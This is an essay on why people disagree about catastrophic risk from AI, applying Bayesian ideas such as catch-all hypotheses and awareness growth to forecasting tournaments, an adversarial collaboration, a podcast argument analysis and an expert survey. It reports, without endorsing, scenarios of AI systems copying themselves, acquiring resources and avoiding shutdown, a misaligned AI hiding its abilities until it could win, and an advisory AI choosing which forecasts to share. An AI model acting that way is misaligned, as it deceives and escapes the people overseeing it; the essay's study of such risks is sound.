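Salmon's ratio is 2 in every row, so people can agree on it without agreeing about the catch-all. But the ratio doesn't determine the probability of either model, and the explosion model's could be anywhere from 38% to 67%. Salmon accepts this because he thinks scientists choose between theories and don't assess one alone. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety, however, needs the total probability of catastrophe, including catastrophes that neither model describes.

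The ratio also doesn't show how badly both theories might be doing. If the likelihoods were 0.002 and 0.001, the ratio would still be 2. But with a likelihood of 0.2 under the catch-all, "something else" would now have a probability of about 94%. Salmon gives the example of the physicist David Brewster, who objected in the 1830s that the wave theory of light couldn't explain the sharp dark lines in sunlight that has passed through certain gases. Salmon points out that the particle theory, which Brewster favoured, couldn't explain them either. A scientist comparing only those two theories could have kept doing so for decades. The explanation lay in the structure of atoms, and it helped to overthrow the physics behind both theories.

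The catch-all may be less hopeless than Salmon thought. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that people can know something about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Someone about to unwrap a book from a friend who loves experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or a collection of poems, even if they can't name another kind of book. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed also has a reason to expect today's to fail. Savage thought the catch-all's probability would usually be very small, but the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended making it fairly high because of the history of science.

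For AI's effects on society, Shimony's advice seems better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the forecast "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. They add that the harm some people suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. A person could reasonably give the catch-all hypothesis a low probability when predicting what AI will be able to do in two years and a much higher one when predicting how society will respond.

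### Adding a new hypothesis

Once someone explains the intelligence explosion to Femi, he has to give it some probability, but his existing probabilities already add up to 100%. If he has kept a catch-all hypothesis, he can take the probability from there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes doctors who learn of a new disease. The new disease is "peeled off" from "some unknown disease", and the probabilities of the known diseases stay the same.

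Without a catch-all, the probabilities of the old hypotheses have to fall to make room for a new one. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that they should fall by the same proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. Mahtani illustrates this with a weather forecast. Someone gives cold rain a probability of 40% and cold snow 10%, and then realises that it might be misty instead. If mist gets 20%, cold rain falls to 32% and cold snow to 8%, which is still four to one. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because ordinary conditioning would undo the change. If the person learned that there would be no mist, they would return to 40% and 10%.

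The rule doesn't determine the 20% figure. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that it leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined. Two people who follow the rule could assign an intelligence explosion probabilities of 1% and 50% when they first hear of it.

Keeping the old ratios between the probabilities of hypotheses can also be a mistake. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone whose partner claims to be working late but is seen entering the house of the person's best friend. The person suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party, which the person had not considered. An affair now seems less probable relative to an ordinary friendship, so the ratio between two old hypotheses has changed. Similarly, someone alarmed by the results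 of AI tests might reasonably become less alarmed on first hearing that testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

A defender of the rule could say that the person does this in two steps, first adding the new possibility with the ratios unchanged and then updating the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the supposed update, since the person has learned no new fact. Schipper (2025) offers another explanation, that a person who slightly distrusts their own prior may switch to a different one when they become aware of something new.

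Mahtani gives two examples that make the problem harder to avoid. In the first, a guest in a shared flat starts with a 50% probability that the singer is the landlord and 50% that it is Bob, a tenant. On realising that there might be another tenant, the guest should keep the landlord and Bob equally probable, perhaps at a third each, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from a half to two thirds. In the second, someone about to toss a fair coin thinks that the tails side always shows a lion. On learning that some coins show Stonehenge instead, they should keep heads at 50% and divide the other 50% between the lion and Stonehenge. The probabilities and possibilities have the same structure in both cases, yet the new possibility reduces the probability of both old ones in the first case and only that of the lion in the second. Mahtani concludes that no formal rule about the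 old probabilities can give the right answer in both. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that a theory must first model how a person's set of possibilities changes, and only then specify how to spread probability over it.

Suppose two people each give "dangerous" and "safe" 50%, and the only danger either has considered is AI agents pursuing their own goals. Both then hear that criminals could misuse obedient systems. If one of them reached 50% by judging how probable runaway agents are, misuse is an additional danger, and the total for "dangerous" should rise. If the other took the 50% from a survey of experts about danger of every kind, that figure already covers misuse and should stay the same. A long list of possible catastrophes could therefore reasonably alarm one of them and not the other, even though they started with the same numbers.

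### Different words and different standards

A description can solve Femi's problem, but Grace has already heard many. Her difficulty is closer to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called incommensurability, the lack of a common vocabulary or standard for fully stating and comparing two theories. Kuhn argued that supporters of rival scientific theories can talk past each other because the theories give the same words different meanings. For instance, followers of Ptolemy used "planet" for the Sun but not the Earth, while followers of Copernicus used it for the Earth but not the Sun.

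In the strong form of incommensurability, the two sides share no terms for the evidence and no standard for judging it. They couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio, because neither could say what the other's theory predicts. In the weak form, some terms don't translate, but the two sides share enough language to compare many predictions. Kuhn later defended a local version of the weak form, in which only a small group of connected terms fails to translate.

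The astronomers' dispute fits the weak form. Salmon notes that Venus should always look like a crescent in Ptolemy's system, but should vary from a thin crescent to an almost full disc in Copernicus's. Both sides could understand these predictions whatever they meant by "planet", and Galileo used his telescope to observe the phases that Copernicus's system predicted.

People can also differ in the standards they use to judge theories. Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards scientists share, but observed that scientists apply them differently and that they can conflict. Salmon thinks much of this disagreement can be expressed in Bayesian terms, because judgements about simplicity and consistency, for example, affect a theory's prior.

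Narayanan and Kapoor see the AI dispute as a clash of worldviews, but they seem to have a weak form of incommensurability in mind. They report that they had eight to ten moderated conversations with people from the other camp in a year, and that talking in real time made it much easier to understand each other. If the incommensurability were strong, more conversation would hardly have helped.

Hawthorne suggests a way to tell when two people are using one phrase for two hypotheses. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two scientists have made all their relevant background knowledge explicit and still disagree greatly about how likely important evidence is under a hypothesis, they must understand that hypothesis differently.

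Carol and Dan disagreed about how often safe AI would produce alarming test results because they held different beliefs about how testers work. They could have written those beliefs down and then agreed on the likelihoods, without changing what they meant by "safe". Because of its condition about background knowledge, Hawthorne's principle would apply only if they had written the beliefs down and still disagreed about the likelihoods. In practice nobody can list every background belief, so a large gap in likelihoods is a reason to ask what each side means by its words, but doesn't prove that the two sides mean different things.

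### Is superintelligence incoherent or impossible?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "superintelligence is incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". If the concept is incoherent as defined, they are in Grace's position and need a better definition. If it is impossible as defined, they understand the hypothesis and give it a probability at or near zero. The two objections need different replies, so it helps to try a particular definition.

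*AI 2027* concerns a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. This definition is clear enough to be tested against particular tasks, and such a system is impossible if the best humans already do about as well as anyone could at even one of them. But a system that far surpassed people at AI research, hacking and strategy could be just as dangerous even if it only matched them at predicting elections, so Alexander could drop "every" from the definition and keep nearly all of his argument.

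With the weaker definition, the disagreement is largely factual. The two questions are whether AI could become far better than people at the tasks that bring power, and whether such a system could get around the limits that institutions place on it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the second question by saying that external bottlenecks would remain. They also say that human choices could lead to radically different futures, "including AI 2027", and that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. They couldn't say either of these things if they found the rival scenario meaningless, so their hypothesis space includes it, although they give it little weight.

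Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They argue that the idea is so imprecise that people might not know whether someone had built AGI, even after the event. Two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may then have no way to find out who was right. Defining AGI by particular tasks would solve this, and Narayanan and Kapoor plan to measure when AI agents cross capability thresholds in various fields.

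They make a related complaint about long-range scenarios, which they regard as meaningful only within the other worldview. Taken literally, this would make a scenario for 2045 another case of Grace's problem, but their reasons instead support giving a high probability to a catch-all hypothesis. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. Similarly, a scenario for 2045 could be intelligible and still deserve very little probability, because most of what might happen by then is something nobody has thought of.

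How far ahead people can predict the effects of AI is a factual question, and past forecasts provide some evidence on it. Giving a high probability to the catch-all hypothesis also doesn't justify refusing every question about 2045. Someone who can't describe the world of 2045 might still estimate the chance that AI companies will be able to shut down their own systems then.

Part of the disagreement is about what people should do rather than about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", since they want people to treat AI as a technology under human control. A prescription has no likelihood, and defining superintelligence won't settle whether people should follow it.

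### Can AI beat people at forecasting and persuasion?

The two sides' most confusing exchange began when Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in an essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

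Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded people for scoring as high as possible in a forecasting contest, so there is no particular reason to think humans have reached the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had rejected this biological view of human ability from the start. They think people are capable because they have mastered tools, which now include AI. They wrote that after several readings they still couldn't tell exactly where they and Alexander disagreed.

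Alexander's argument is about what human brains can do, while the prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" is about what people can do with training, teammates and tools. "AI will beat humans at forecasting" can therefore mean two different hypotheses, as Hawthorne's principle would suggest. Both sides could accept that AI will beat an untrained person working from memory, because the prediction doesn't cover that case.

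The prediction covers a contest between AI and a trained team with simple tools, which the definition doesn't settle. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a team can get close to the "irreducible error", the error that no forecaster could remove with the data available. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21 and one who always says 60% will average 0.22, so the second forecaster has little room to improve.

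But suppose the same data contain an unnoticed clue that divides these events into two halves, one that happens 90% of the time and one that happens 50% of the time. A forecaster who used it would average 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data and training can improve forecasts, but doubt that heavy computation would give AI a decisive advantage, as it does in chess. The factual question is how many useful clues AI could find in the available data that a well-equipped team could not. Alexander's point about evolution gives a reason to expect some, but doesn't show how many.

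The answer also depends on which tools the team may use. If the tools include the best AI system, the team can copy its forecasts and tie with it. "AI will not outperform people" would then be almost true by definition, however good AI became. The original prediction avoids this by mentioning only simple tools, but the later remark that human ability includes AI brings the problem back. A better test would compare the AI alone, the team with simple tools, and the team with the AI. It would show separately whether the AI surpasses the team with simple tools and whether people add anything to the AI's performance. Results from current systems can bear on the dispute only if both sides first agree on which comparison matters.

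A test of persuasion needs more definitions. It would have to establish what the target's interests are without relying on the persuader's account of them, and specify whether the target may also ask an AI for advice. The argument about irreducible error doesn't apply to persuasion, because it depends on how much can be learned about an election from the available data, whereas persuasion depends on how well people resist pressure and deception.

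Counting AI among people's tools also assumes that it works for the people using it. That is reasonable in the normal technology model, where organisations monitor their AI systems and restrict what they can do. In the intelligence explosion model, the team might need protection from the system advising it, and better forecasts from that system would be of little use if it chose which ones to share. Both sides could therefore use the phrase "people with AI tools" and still disagree about whether the tools would work for those people.

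## What forecasting studies and recorded arguments show

People who disagree are less likely to be talking about different things when they answer the same written question. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

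When the results came out in July 2023, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. By then the institute had held a more intensive debate among fewer people.

### Eight weeks of argument

This second study, the source of the 0.12% and 20% in the worked example, ran in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential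 catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began their search for this second group with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from 333 to 208.

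Little of that was due to the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them citing the public and political response to AI risk. One sceptic saw about an even chance of revising a tiny forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, realised that it must therefore already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's main arguments much as the other side would have. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that survival would require many things to go right.

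### How the gap changes with the question

The factor of 208 belongs to one question. The same people gave very different gaps on related ones.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Concerned odds ÷ sceptics' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of six bad outcomes from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
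| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Someone develops "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.8 |

The six bad outcomes are three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population, and two ways life could become miserable for most people. "Powerful AI" means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The sceptics therefore expected very capable AI about as confidently as the concerned group did, but the two groups disagreed about what would follow and when. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability of a bad outcome before 2100, while the sceptics gave 12% to the following century and 20% to the eight centuries after that. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

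These answers resemble the split between the two models of AI. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, and the concerned group gave 4%. In follow-up calls, sceptics said that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. Narayanan and Kapoor describe delays of this kind.

The agreement about the next 1,000 years is weaker evidence of a shared outlook. People can reach the same total probability by different routes, as the capability modeller and the deployment modeller did when both gave 1/4. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that most research on forecasting skill covers forecasts of two years or less.

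### Measuring what a question is worth

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They allowed ten minutes for most questions and about an hour for four. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The risk if it didn't happen can be calculated from those numbers and the participant's estimate of the overall risk.

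The study's first measure, the value of information, is the amount someone expects to learn about the risk from the answer:

value = P(C) × D(risk if C, risk now) + P(not C) × D(risk if not C, risk now)

C is the event, and D measures how far one probability is from another:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Because the formula uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would in plain percentage points, but the value still shrinks as the risk approaches zero. Suppose two people agree that an event has a 50% chance of happening if catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. With base-10 logarithms, the value of learning whether the event happens is 0.053 for someone who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and 0.00036 for someone who starts with 0.1%. The first value is about 150 times the second, though the two people differ only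 in their starting probabilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues also express each value as a share of what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. This removes most of the distortion, giving about 22% and 10% in the same example. Each camp's best question on the list still scored low, at about 1% of the maximum for the median sceptic and about 2% for the median concerned participant. When each person could choose their own best question, the medians rose to 10% for sceptics and 5% for concerned participants.

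The camps' best questions differed. The sceptics' list included questions about progress in lethal technologies and AI interference in an election, while the concerned group's list included questions about a war between major powers and a theoretical solution to alignment.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people should expect the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement. Their disagreement is measured as the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log odds. If they share likelihoods, new evidence can change the first gap but not the second. Evidence that the 0.12% sceptic and the 20% expert both considered ten times as likely if catastrophe will happen as if it won't would multiply their measured disagreement by about three and a half. So a question whose answer increases disagreement on this measure doesn't show that two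 people have different models.

The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". For the median pair, the answer should reduce the disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7.

In one pair of forecasters, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. A positive finding would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap to 30 percentage points. Without such a finding, Yael's estimate would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19 points. The gap narrows on average if the finding is given a compromise probability of 22%, but Yael's own figure was 31.5%. With Yael's figure, the expected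 gap stays at 22.7 points, because a coherent forecaster doesn't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average.

### Do the two camps share likelihoods?

Dividing a person's odds after an event by their odds before it gives a likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on their starting odds. The table shows this ratio for the METR question and for a question about whether world output would rise by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

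| Participant | Chance of the event | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it happens | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR finding** | | | | | |
| Kim (sceptic) | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | 263 | 0.75 |
| Gus (sceptic) | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 10.5 | 0.67 |
| Flint (sceptic) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 1.1 | 0.98 |
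| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Riley (concerned) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| Ume (concerned) | 6% | 60% | 3% | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| **Growth above 15%** | | | | | |
| Ash (sceptic) | 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| Dean (sceptic) | 11% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Vincent (concerned) | 35% | 30% | 60% | 3.5 | 0.38 |
| Stella (concerned) | 52% | 10% | 1% | 0.09 | 2.2 |

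Four of the seven people in the upper half fit the priors explanation well. Flint, Blake, Yael and Riley started anywhere from 0.2% to 30%, yet a positive METR finding multiplied each person's odds by between 1.1 and 1.5. Riley's odds are 39 times Flint's before the finding and 41 times after it, so the ratio between them stays nearly constant, as it would if they differed only in their priors.

Riley and Flint disagree about what it would mean if the finding didn't appear. Riley thought it more likely than not, so its absence would be reassuring and would reduce the factor between their odds to 28. Flint expected no such finding and would learn almost nothing from its absence. Two people can therefore agree about how alarming an event would be and still draw different conclusions from years in which it doesn't happen.

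The views of Kim, Gus and Ume are harder to explain by differences in priors. Kim thought that an AI able to spread like a virus would make extinction much more plausible, even if most AI were aligned. Ume reasoned that a misaligned AI with such abilities would hide them until it could win, so an AI that demonstrated them in a test would probably be aligned. The same finding would multiply the odds Kim gives extinction by 263 and divide Ume's by almost 50.

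These reactions are atypical, since Rosenberg and colleagues discuss some of them because they are so large. Of the 22 people, 17 would become more worried after a positive finding, three less worried, and two would not change their minds. All three who would become less worried were in the concerned group.

The camps differ somewhat on average. The median update was from 0.1% to 0.25% among sceptics (a ratio of 2.5) and from 22.9% to 30.5% in the concerned group (a ratio of 1.5). But these averages depend heavily on the method. Comparing each group's median forecast before the event with its median forecast after it gives ratios of 10 and 1, because the median forecaster is then a different person. On either measure, the differences within each camp are much larger than the difference between the camps.

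The growth question shows this even more clearly. The camps' probability forecasts did not overlap, as the lowest in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%. But each camp was divided over what such growth would imply. In the concerned group, five people would become more worried and six less. Among the sceptics, five would become more worried, two less, and four would not change.

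Vincent thought that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common, so rapid growth would be a bad sign. Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that met the definition would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Vincent and Stella were both in the concerned group, but their likelihood ratios differed by a factor of nearly 40.

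So the participants used different models, but the models didn't correspond to the two camps. One causal link appeared in both. A sceptic called James argued that an AI causing harm would prompt people to respond, much as an immune system does, so a bad event alone was no reason to raise the forecast. Some concerned participants said a METR result would reassure them because it might lead to a strong policy response. Rosenberg and colleagues had recruited for two sets of views about AI risk, but they conclude that they were measuring many.

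### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

Some of the variation in these ratios may come from people picturing different events. A positive METR finding is composite evidence, just as "AI is dangerous" is a composite hypothesis. It could describe a model that barely passes a generous test, or one that escapes and resists a government's efforts to stop it. Someone who thinks AI is safe will mostly imagine the first, and someone who thinks it is dangerous will give more weight to the second. They might report different likelihood ratios now but react the same way once they read the actual finding.

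The forecasts also changed with the time people spent on them. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median risk estimate, which started at 25%, was 37% given such disasters after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% on a near-identical question after about an hour's thought. Individual answers after the hour ranged from 6% to 90%.

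People also reacted to real events in ways they hadn't predicted. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet growing political attention to AI was the most common reason they gave for lowering their forecasts. The likelihood ratios are best read as rough evidence of the direction in which people would change their forecasts.

One of the questions asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open Hilbert problems or one of the open Millennium Prize problems. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both of the last two lists, seems to have settled it. In 2023 the median sceptic gave such a solution a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither camp thought it would affect the risk much. The sceptics' median risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10%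 if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. Someone from either camp whose estimate of the risk barely changed after the proof would have been consistent with these forecasts.

### Default success and default failure

Teshi, a concerned participant, explained the gap by saying that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. This explanation has little to do with any particular piece of evidence.

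A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. If extinction needs four steps and each has a 20% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is 0.16%. If survival needs three safeguards and each has a 93% chance of holding, the risk is about 20%. Those results are close to the two camps' medians, even though none of the assumed probabilities looks extreme.

The two calculations can't both be right, because the probabilities of survival and extinction must add up to one. The first assumes that people survive any course of events that isn't on the list, and the second assumes that they die if any one safeguard fails. Here the dispute over the catch-all is about how dangerous "something else" would be.

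Blake and a concerned participant called Wesley discussed this in one of their recorded calls. Blake doubted that existing safeguards were sufficient and didn't know whether better ones would arrive in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how these beliefs were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley then asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and argued that even if nobody can predict the future, it doesn't follow that people come out fine in 99% of the unpredicted cases.

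Both groups appealed to history. The sceptics pointed out that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

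A defender of the deflationary thesis can accurately describe all this as a difference in priors, specifically over the probability of catastrophe given "something else". But that description offers little help in choosing a question for 2030. A METR finding or a year of rapid growth is evidence about the dangers people have already listed, and much weaker evidence about the ones they haven't. This may partly explain why two months of searching produced no question that would close much of the gap.

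### Where recorded arguments clash

Researchers can also compare arguments without bringing the speakers together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI language models to analyse what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including some the speaker left unstated, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

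On existential risk, this gave 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and found contradictions in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then searched the contradictory pairs for incompatible premises about the same proposition. A conflict between premises counted as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

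One pair is the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block hostile AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their underlying disagreements are about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

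| Type of premise | Share of root clashes | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5.5% |

If speakers disagreed equally often over every type of premise, the two columns would match. Speakers disagree much more often than that over forecasts and causal claims, and only about half as often over facts. Koçak and colleagues take this to mean that the debate is about what will happen and how the world works.

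One would expect these results if people accepted the same facts but used different models, and also if they agreed on the possible mechanisms but gave them different probabilities. Podcast guests who say that a superintelligence will escape control, or that engineers will design it not to, seldom give a probability, so someone who is 90% confident and someone who is 60% confident could make the same statement. The results therefore count against the idea that the two sides have simply heard different facts, but they don't show whether the sides differ in their priors or their models.

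Definitions account for few of the clashes, but this is weak evidence that the two sides share a hypothesis space, because the method counts a clash only when both speakers make a claim about the same proposition. If one speaker has never considered a possibility, the method records no clash over it. For example, it might count no clash between a speaker who worries about runaway goals and one who worries only about misuse.

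Still, people who argue about existential risk appear to share enough language to contradict each other, which fits the weak form of incommensurability better than the strong one. Their conclusions were incompatible in 82% of pairs, and in all but 49 of those pairs the models found at least one proposition that the speakers disputed. In a parallel analysis of AI companionship, only 26% of opposing conclusions were incompatible, and the speakers more often seemed to be discussing different things.

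The evidence comes from a single podcast that leans towards science and technology, and each of the 193 conclusions appears in dozens of pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this repetition by resampling the conclusions, and still find an excess of causal clashes of between 6 and 17 percentage points. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their review did not cover how the clashes were sorted into types.

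### Experts who don't know the arguments

Researchers can look for missing ideas more directly by asking people what they have heard of. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics and 9% safety researchers. Most of the people invited had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and roughly one in ten replied.

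Many of them did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

Field also found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The "controllable tool" group knew less about safety concepts. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15%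 agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. If so, those sceptics are in Femi's position and need a description more than evidence.

The survey supports this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And people can have the idea without knowing the term. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in advanced AI.

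Field gave each participant a short passage, one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them clearly changed opinions. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the adversarial collaboration was a much stronger one. Its sceptics read the main arguments, questioned AI risk experts and spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and their median forecast ended at 0.12%. So although unfamiliarity may explain why some experts have never worried about AI, it can't explain why these sceptics remained unworried.

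The two clusters also don't exactly match the two models of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, but their argument doesn't require AI to lack goals. Most of Field's respondents weren't at the extremes either. The average academic was almost exactly neutral on whether future AI would be a tool without goals.

### Values, peers and motives

If people chose their beliefs about AI to suit their values, friends or interests, neither priors nor models would explain their disagreement.

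Values seem to play a small part in the arguments people make aloud. They account for 11% of the root clashes on existential risk, less than their share of the premises. Speakers often leave values unstated, but the analysis used language models to infer missing premises, and they classed 42.5% of all the value premises as implicit. Koçak and colleagues also cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that moral conflict isn't the cause. That overstates its findings, because the four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues tested did not include moral values. There are hints of common ground in the participants' remarks, though. One sceptic thought the policy response to a 1% chance of most people dying should be the same as to a 25% chance.

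Values could still affect beliefs without appearing in anyone's argument. In Field's survey, people who wanted artificial general intelligence soon tended to agree that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off, scoring 3.4 on a five-point scale. Those who never wanted it built scored 1.8. People who want the technology may persuade themselves that it is safe, or people who think it is safe may see no reason to wait. Respondents were surveyed only once, so the results fit either explanation.

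The evidence for social influence is stronger. Of all the questions about events before 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. Learning that alignment researchers had become less worried would not change the median sceptic's forecast. One sceptic doubled a forecast after noticing that most of the other forecasts were higher.

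Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly a reasonable use of information. If people whose judgement someone trusts have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something worth knowing. But each camp trusts its own members. Aumann's theorem applies to people who treat each other's opinions as evidence, but these participants mostly attributed the other camp's opinions to faulty reasoning. Two groups that trust only themselves could keep disagreeing for as long as each sees that its own members haven't changed their minds, even if both groups had the same model of AI.

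One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which gives them a reason to believe it. The reader accepted that superforecasters might be biased too, but thought they had much less to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%. Another reader offered an explanation for the finding that the concerned group put more trust in long theoretical arguments. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide, so the group might use long arguments because its position requires them, not because it prefers theory.

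A third comment suggests testing whether people concerned about AI trust long chains of reasoning on most subjects or only on AI. Those who trust them on most subjects have a general standard of evidence, which may be good or bad. Those who trust them only on AI may be making an exception for a conclusion they like. The same test would work for sceptics who doubt such arguments about AI but accept them elsewhere. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to know the answer.

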